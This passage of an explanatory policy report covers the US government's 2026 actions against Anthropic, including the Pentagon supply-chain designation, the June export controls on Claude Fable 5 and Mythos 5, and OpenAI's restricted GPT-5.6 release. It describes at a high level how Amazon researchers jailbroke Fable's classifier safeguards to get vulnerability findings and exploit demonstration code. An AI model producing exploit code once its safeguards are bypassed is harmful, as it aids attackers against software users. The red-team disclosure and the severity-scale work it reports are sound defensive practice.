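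The Pentagon may therefore continue to exclude Anthropic from its information technology purchases and keep Claude off its systems. The designation has no end date, but the Secretary must review it once a year. The first review is due by about March 2027. The Pentagon cannot rely on the cancelled Section 3252 designation, but this probably makes little practical difference because Section 4713 covers a much wider range of products.

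Military contractors may not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on work for the Pentagon, but they may use Claude for other customers, as the D.C. Circuit judges noted in their April statement. A company that writes logistics software for both the Army and a supermarket chain can use Claude only on the supermarket's version. If both versions use a single codebase, the company has to separate the work or give up Claude. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported in July that agencies were directing contractors to comply. Contractors may otherwise do business with Anthropic, including buying from it or investing in it, because Hegseth's wider ban has no legal effect. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* gave the same advice in April, after the government's lawyers had backed away from the ban in court.

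Civilian agencies are free to buy Claude. The law allows government-wide exclusions, but as Mayer Brown explained, this exclusion applies only to Pentagon contracts, and Lin's judgment bars agencies from enforcing the President's directive. Agencies can still choose another supplier for any lawful reason. The head of a civilian agency could also make a separate determination under Section 4713 and, after the September ruling, would not need to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

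Private customers with no Pentagon work can use Claude as before, since neither designation ever applied to them.

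## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order also affected Anthropic's private customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable stayed off for 18 days.

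### Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable generally available with strong safeguards against misuse, but gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and stop the model from answering requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin of safety.

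That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also concerned about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according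 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials were already uneasy about who was using Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive the version launched in April. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other outlets named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

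According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed source who said that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. These reports rely on anonymous sources, but they would explain why the controls covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak cannot. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted partners, so a flaw in Fable's safeguards was no reason to restrict it, but doubts about those partners would have been a reason.

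### The calls on 11 and 12 June

Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico's reporting. Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. Amodei told them that the weakness was limited and specific, and that it did not let a user remove the model's safety rules entirely. Anthropic's staff added that people could get the same results from other models. The officials were "unmoved" and felt they had "proof", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

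An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. Anthropic left them up. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick then phoned Amodei, at President Trump's direction, to warn him that a letter was coming. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei called back that night after realising he would in effect have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

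Lutnick's reported reply is awkward for the government because the order formally restricted only foreign access. If he wanted a complete shutdown, he was using export law to take a product away from American customers, which is not its purpose.

### A rule about foreign nationals

The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff and, for example, a French engineer on a work visa in Ohio. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties"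 if the company did not comply, according to the Reuters account in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address may show roughly where a customer is, but not their nationality, and a single business account can serve employees from a dozen countries. The order also took effect immediately, so the company had no time to build a document-checking system. Anthropic left its older models running because the letter did not cover them.

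### Recklessness or a misunderstanding

The administration blamed Anthropic. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) attributed the charge of "recklessness" to a senior official. Another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway: "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." That official's anger was partly personal. Some in the administration had argued for giving Anthropic another chance after the Pentagon dispute, and the official said the company had let them down, in words that Axios used as its headline, *They screwed us* (2026).

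David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a "misunderstanding" and said it was out of proportion to a narrow finding. The company said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It also said it had warned at launch that probably no developer could prevent every jailbreak. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards beforehand.

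Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected. The government has not published anything that shows which account is right.

Anthropic has the better evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was. It reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with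 the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The government has published no technical findings in reply. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that does such work, according to S&P Global (2026). Less than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the 90-minute deadline, so if the evaluation concerned Amazon's finding, officials did it very quickly.

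The officials have a stronger case about Anthropic's conduct. The company had told the public for two months that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and its only reason for saying Fable was different was the safeguards. A flaw in them deserved attention even if the first output it allowed was harmless. Anthropic could have paused Fable for a weekend while both sides examined the report. But nobody could have built and tested a fix in 90 minutes, and it is hard to blame a company for failing to address a threat that officials would not describe.

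Some observers suspected the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion when he celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. But two weeks later, the government also sought limits on a model from OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration. That suggests officials were worried about the technology as well as the company, though the order to Anthropic carried criminal penalties and OpenAI received only a request.

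### How an is-informed letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally imposes new export controls by publishing a rule, often after inviting public comment, a process that can take many months. With an is-informed letter, BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a specified export, and the requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. Those letters concerned particular buyers, while the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

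Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that concern. But the firm found no precedent for responding with a worldwide rule that applies the same restrictions to a Canadian hospital as to a Chinese intelligence agency.

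The other ground is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before.

At the House hearing, members asked Kessler why other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Skipping that approval makes some sense for the first ground, because the letter only creates the need for a licence, and the other departments can give their views once the company applies. The procedure is meant to be fast, and a warning about diversion to foreign spies would be of little use after a long committee process.

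Kessler's answer is less satisfactory on the second ground. Two Democratic and two Republican House members had already written to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), noting that the 2018 act requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. They asked whether the department had followed that process or had a basis for skipping it. His general remarks about is-informed letters do not answer that question.

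### Does using a model count as an export?

Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in California who shows a Chinese colleague a controlled chip design has made a deemed export. It is much less clear that Anthropic makes a deemed export when the same colleague asks Claude a question.

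*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. The clearest candidate is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Claude, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers it needed to fix the safeguards.

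The government might also be controlling the model's answers. Export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could qualify. This is probably the government's most promising theory, but it would justify blocking only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on every answer, including help with a spreadsheet, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones.

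Lutnick's letter restricted access to the running model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access does not fit the definition of a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable sees the text it produces, but not its weights, architecture or source code. BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and all three opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote its analysis. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes a mismatch between the law, which concerns separate transfers of an identifiable item, and a model, which is a continuously available service.

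In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Critics of the order take this as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

The Commerce Department's best reply is that access to a model can leak some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.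 By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a chatbot's reply should not count as a controlled release just because it could be used for distillation.

Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order's legal basis was. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. After the text came out, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The text favours the sceptics, because Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

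### Why no court ruled on the order

The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute Judge Lin had used to review the Pentagon's designation. A company that receives an is-informed letter therefore cannot bring the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. It can still argue that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, but those claims are harder to win, especially when the government invokes national security. The letter is also private, so customers harmed by it may not know what it requires.

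Suing is slow and risky for the company. It has to obey the letter while the case proceeds or face prosecution, and it would be suing the agency that can grant it a licence. Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On 23 June it sued in a federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and that federal law protects the free flow of "informational materials" such as Fable's answers. A week later the government withdrew the controls, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department's reading of the law therefore remains untested, and the department can use it again.

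### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think are impossible for any current model. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

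On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. His second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100, all of them American companies or federal agencies.

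Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could check a list of a hundred organisations, but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic said it had deployed Fable. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately summarises CAISI's view of the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic had been reckless to release Fable.

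Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick listed in his final letter: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic went further in its own announcement, promising government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with help from its engineers. It also promised prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, computing power and staff for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

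Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. But Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments" or if circumstances changed. Reimposing it could shut down Anthropic's main product again. Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion, pointed out that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

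The company also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. On 12 June the two sides argued about whether Anthropic was taking the problem seriously, and an agreed scale would have given them something more specific to discuss.

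### Reactions abroad

Foreign users lost access without warning. The order affected some of the many foreign governments and companies that had been asking for Mythos since April to help secure their own software. Kohli (2026) told Indian readers on 14 June, in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, that businesses had seen a model they relied on disappear overnight. She proposed "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country controls.

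The order also undercut the administration's efforts to sell American AI overseas. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, described anger in Europe and gains for Chinese competitors.

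Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble, accepted in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might have been a mistake or an overreaction, but denied that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support him on intent, because the order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries and ended up cutting off Americans too. This may not do much to reassure a European company deciding whether to depend on Claude, because the company has to plan for losing access whatever Washington's motive.

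At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. The partial release on 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations. On 30 June, a licence was no longer needed, but Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government on restoring access for its foreign partners.

### The voluntary framework

The administration was already preparing a gentler system. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June, ten days before the letter, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May. According to Axios, he postponed it because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

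The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer, since this first release is limited to those partners.

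The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified some gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models together in government systems would also attract hackers.

The order's wording does not bar mandatory licensing, although officials often cite it as if it did. Under the relevant clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which would include the Commerce Department's power over exports. Lutnick's letter did not breach the text of the order, though it may have contradicted its spirit.

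### OpenAI's turn

In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had been showing the government its plans for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer.

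Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is less direct. It describes the companies as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as though OpenAI informed the government only as a courtesy.

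OpenAI complied but said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It also argued that its strongest version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI released GPT 5.6 to everyone on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given it the "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

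### Is this licensing?

Under a formal licensing system, a company cannot legally release a product until an official approves it. No American law requires such approval for AI models, so the White House statement correctly describes the law. Critics argue that, in practice, companies now face much the same restriction. The day after the Anthropic letter, someone familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now dare to defy the White House.

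Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when a member of Congress asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. He replied that any developer tempted to ignore the executive order's process now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. A company can decline a request from an official who has said this, but it would be taking a large risk with its product.

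The informal system is less burdensome than licensing in some ways. OpenAI waited 13 days between its limited and general releases, and most developers have not had to wait at all. But a licensing law would normally specify which products need permission, what the applicant must show, how long the decision may take and where to appeal, and Anthropic had none of those protections in June.

The main defence of the government's approach is that regulation is too slow for the risks. A new model can reach millions of people on its first day, and a jailbreak can spread online within hours, while a regulation takes months to write and may be out of date by then. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Mayer Brown noted that the department had used its existing tools against what it saw as a serious threat, and could still adopt more precise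 controls later. Officials also learned much from direct talks with Anthropic's engineers, and the dispute ended in less than three weeks, before a court would probably have ruled.

This is a good argument for an emergency power to pause a release, and Anthropic does not really oppose one. Amodei had argued in an essay that same month that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, provided there were protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government resorts to emergency controls and private pressure because it has no trusted process for assessing models and no proportionate remedies.

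The need to act quickly cannot justify keeping the rules secret once the emergency is over. The framework was due by 1 August. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not made it public in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

The executive order classifies only the hacking tests, not the terms on which companies submit their models. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since an adversary could learn from the details what the government can and cannot detect. But a developer that has not seen the terms cannot know what it would be volunteering for.

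## How politicians tied the dispute to AI regulation

For most of a year before the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the company and the Trump administration had argued about state AI laws, chip sales to China, the people Anthropic hired and whether its models were politically biased. By February 2026 many politicians had an opinion of Anthropic, and some treated the contract dispute as part of the wider fight over regulating AI.

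### The quarrel of 2025

In spring 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the President's main tax and spending bill. The ban was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but the bill set no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. Anthropic lobbied against the ban in private, and in June Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with nearly every Republican senator voting for the outcome Anthropic had sought.

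Semafor reported in May that Trump officials also resented Anthropic's hiring of three people from the Biden administration: Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute, and the White House advisers Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had called Trump a "feudal warlord". He also wanted tighter limits on selling advanced AI chips to China than the administration did. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the President's plans for data centres, federal use of AI and safety testing, but called strict export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps".

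In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, officials close to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, looked into whether Anthropic's model Claude was "woke". By September the administration was also in conflict with Anthropic over the company's usage policy, which limited surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

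Sacks made the quarrel public on 14 October, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

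He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He also called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

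A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed the company's government contracts, its praise for the President's AI plan and his own attendance at an energy summit with Trump. He said Anthropic hired Republicans as well as Democrats and had former senior Trump officials on its advisory council. He twice quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly, and he noted that the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley shared Anthropic's position on chips.

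Amodei said that Anthropic would prefer one federal standard to state laws but that Congress was moving too slowly. Anthropic had therefore supported SB 53, a California measure that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The measure exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

The exemption undercuts most of Sacks's charge, because a start-up that does not have to comply with the rule cannot be harmed much by it. A weaker version of the charge still holds, because Anthropic already published safety protocols, so a law requiring them burdened it less than a large competitor that did not. But that would be an ordinary commercial advantage, and it does not show that Anthropic's stated fears were insincere. Sacks also attributed a great deal of influence over state legislation to one company, when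 almost the whole Senate had just voted to allow such legislation.

Amodei's evidence on political bias was decent but selective. He cited a Stanford study of users' perceptions and a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an earlier Claude model less biased than most competitors. He conceded that no model is balanced in every reply and that anyone can pick out slanted answers.

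*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic. Hoffman is a prominent Democratic donor, so his support was unlikely to help much with the White House.

Anthropic kept trying to mend relations. On 2 December Chhabra, by then its head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Republican Pete Ricketts. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), covered a subject on which the company and many Republicans agreed. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes Amodei's meetings in Washington on 4 December with Trump officials and senators from both parties. Anthropic's disputed conversation with the Pentagon about exceptions to its usage restrictions took place the same day.

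### Did these views cause the designation?

Amodei suggested this in the message to staff that he later apologised for. He had no inside knowledge of how Hegseth decided, so the message is mainly evidence of what he suspected on the evening of Hegseth's post.

Officials gave the contract as their reason, but they described it in the language of the earlier quarrel. Hegseth had done so in a January speech at SpaceX, saying that "Department of War AI will not be woke", which Semafor reported was a reference to Anthropic. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* quotes him saying in the same speech that he wanted models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Hegseth therefore used "woke" partly to describe models whose suppliers restricted what the military could do with them. When Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE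 COMPANY" a few weeks later, he could have meant its politics, its contract terms or both.

As the D.C. Circuit also concluded, the timing is evidence against the view that the government was simply punishing Anthropic for its policy views. The company's lobbying on state laws and its hiring of Biden officials were already public when the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, and the Pentagon kept negotiating for months after Sacks's attack. None of the five main reasons in Michael's memorandum concerned state laws, chip exports or hiring, and no public document shows that Sacks took part in the decision.

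But the timing shows only that Anthropic's views were not enough on their own to cause the designation. They may still have affected how harshly officials reacted once the company refused the clause. An official who already believed that Anthropic exaggerated dangers for profit would be more likely to doubt the sincerity of its concerns about autonomous weapons. There is no known case of a company refusing the same clause while on good terms with the White House, which would be the best test. On the present evidence, the refusal was the immediate cause, and the policy quarrel probably made a severe response more attractive.

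Anthropic also faced political consequences outside government. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in the company because of the dispute.

### Republicans avoid taking sides

The designation was awkward for many congressional Republicans, who had argued for years that regulation would slow American AI companies and help China. Now a Republican administration was trying to exclude one of those companies from military work. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*, published in early March 2026, called the designation the largest regulation ever imposed on an American AI company. That is debatable, since the formal designations covered only military purchasing, but Hegseth's post had gone much further.

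The Republicans who spoke to NOTUS neither defended Hegseth nor directly criticised him. Representative Rob Wittman, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, said only that the United States could not afford to fall behind its adversaries. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, came closest to objecting. He named Anthropic among the "amazing American companies" and said he wanted "all of them in our toolbox". Senator Mike Rounds, who supports preventing states from regulating AI, said he would not comment until he had a full briefing.

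Two trade associations wrote more bluntly on 4 March, before the designation was public. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, Nvidia and Amazon, said that companies and agencies should settle contract disputes by negotiating, and that emergency powers were for "genuine emergencies". The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the Pentagon to "refine" its approach and warned of uncertainty across the industry.

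On 5 March, a self-described bipartisan group of people from national security, business, civil society and technology wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both Armed Services committees, expressing "serious concern" about this use of Section 3252. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the letter. The foundation is a right-leaning technology think tank, so opposition to Hegseth's decision extended beyond Democrats and Anthropic's usual allies.

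When Republicans had to vote, though, they stayed with the administration. In March, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, responded to the dispute by offering an amendment in a House committee, arguing that Anthropic was seeking "reasonable guardrails" and that the Pentagon had threatened to blacklist it for asking. The amendment failed on party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). In the summer, Liccardo got two Republicans to join the letter questioning the legal basis of the June export controls. They may have found it easier to ask about procedure than to vote on whether Hegseth had treated Anthropic fairly.

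### An amendment to limit designations

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, drafted the proposal that most directly addresses Anthropic's complaint. He offered it as an amendment to the House version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill. It would rewrite parts of Section 3252 (House Armed Services Committee, 2026).

Before excluding an American supplier, the Pentagon would have to warn it, give it an unclassified summary of the reasons that is detailed enough for a proper response, and allow it 30 days to reply. Officials would also have to record their evidence, the milder options they considered and why those options would not work. If a threat were imminent, they could exclude the supplier first but would have to explain the decision to the company and Congress within three days.

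The amendment would also bar the Pentagon from excluding an American supplier "directly or indirectly" for refusing to renegotiate or waive a contract term, or for rejecting terms a federal official proposed. This closely matches what happened to Anthropic. The exception for imminent threats would let officials delay the warning, but it does not appear to lift this ban.

An official could still try to get around the amendment by arguing, as Michael did, that the supplier's conduct in the negotiations pointed to a risk of sabotage. The amendment would require the Pentagon to assure Congress that it was not acting for a forbidden purpose, but that assurance would come from the Pentagon itself. Even so, a court would have a clear rule to apply instead of having to infer one from the word "adversary".

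The biggest limitation of Whitesides's amendment is that it would change only Section 3252. Judge Lin has already cancelled the designation under that law, and the one still in force rests on Section 4713. The amendment would also give the Pentagon a new power to terminate an existing contract to reduce supply chain risk.

Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, grouped the amendment with dozens of others for a single vote in early June. Committees usually reserve such packages for measures that neither side strongly opposes, so some Republicans may have been willing to restrict the power in general after declining to defend Anthropic by name. The committee's list does not show the result of the vote, and even an adopted amendment can be removed later. While the amendment would make it harder to designate American firms, a proposal in the same package by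 Elise Stefanik, a Republican, would refer companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies for possible exclusion from all federal purchasing.

### Writing the restrictions into law

Most Democratic senators proposed limits on the military's use of AI rather than on the Pentagon's power to punish a supplier. By 11 March, Adam Schiff of California was drafting what he called "commonsense safeguards" on AI in warfare and surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026).

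If Congress tightened the law, Anthropic could accept an "all lawful uses" clause in the disputed contract with less worry, because fewer uses would be lawful.

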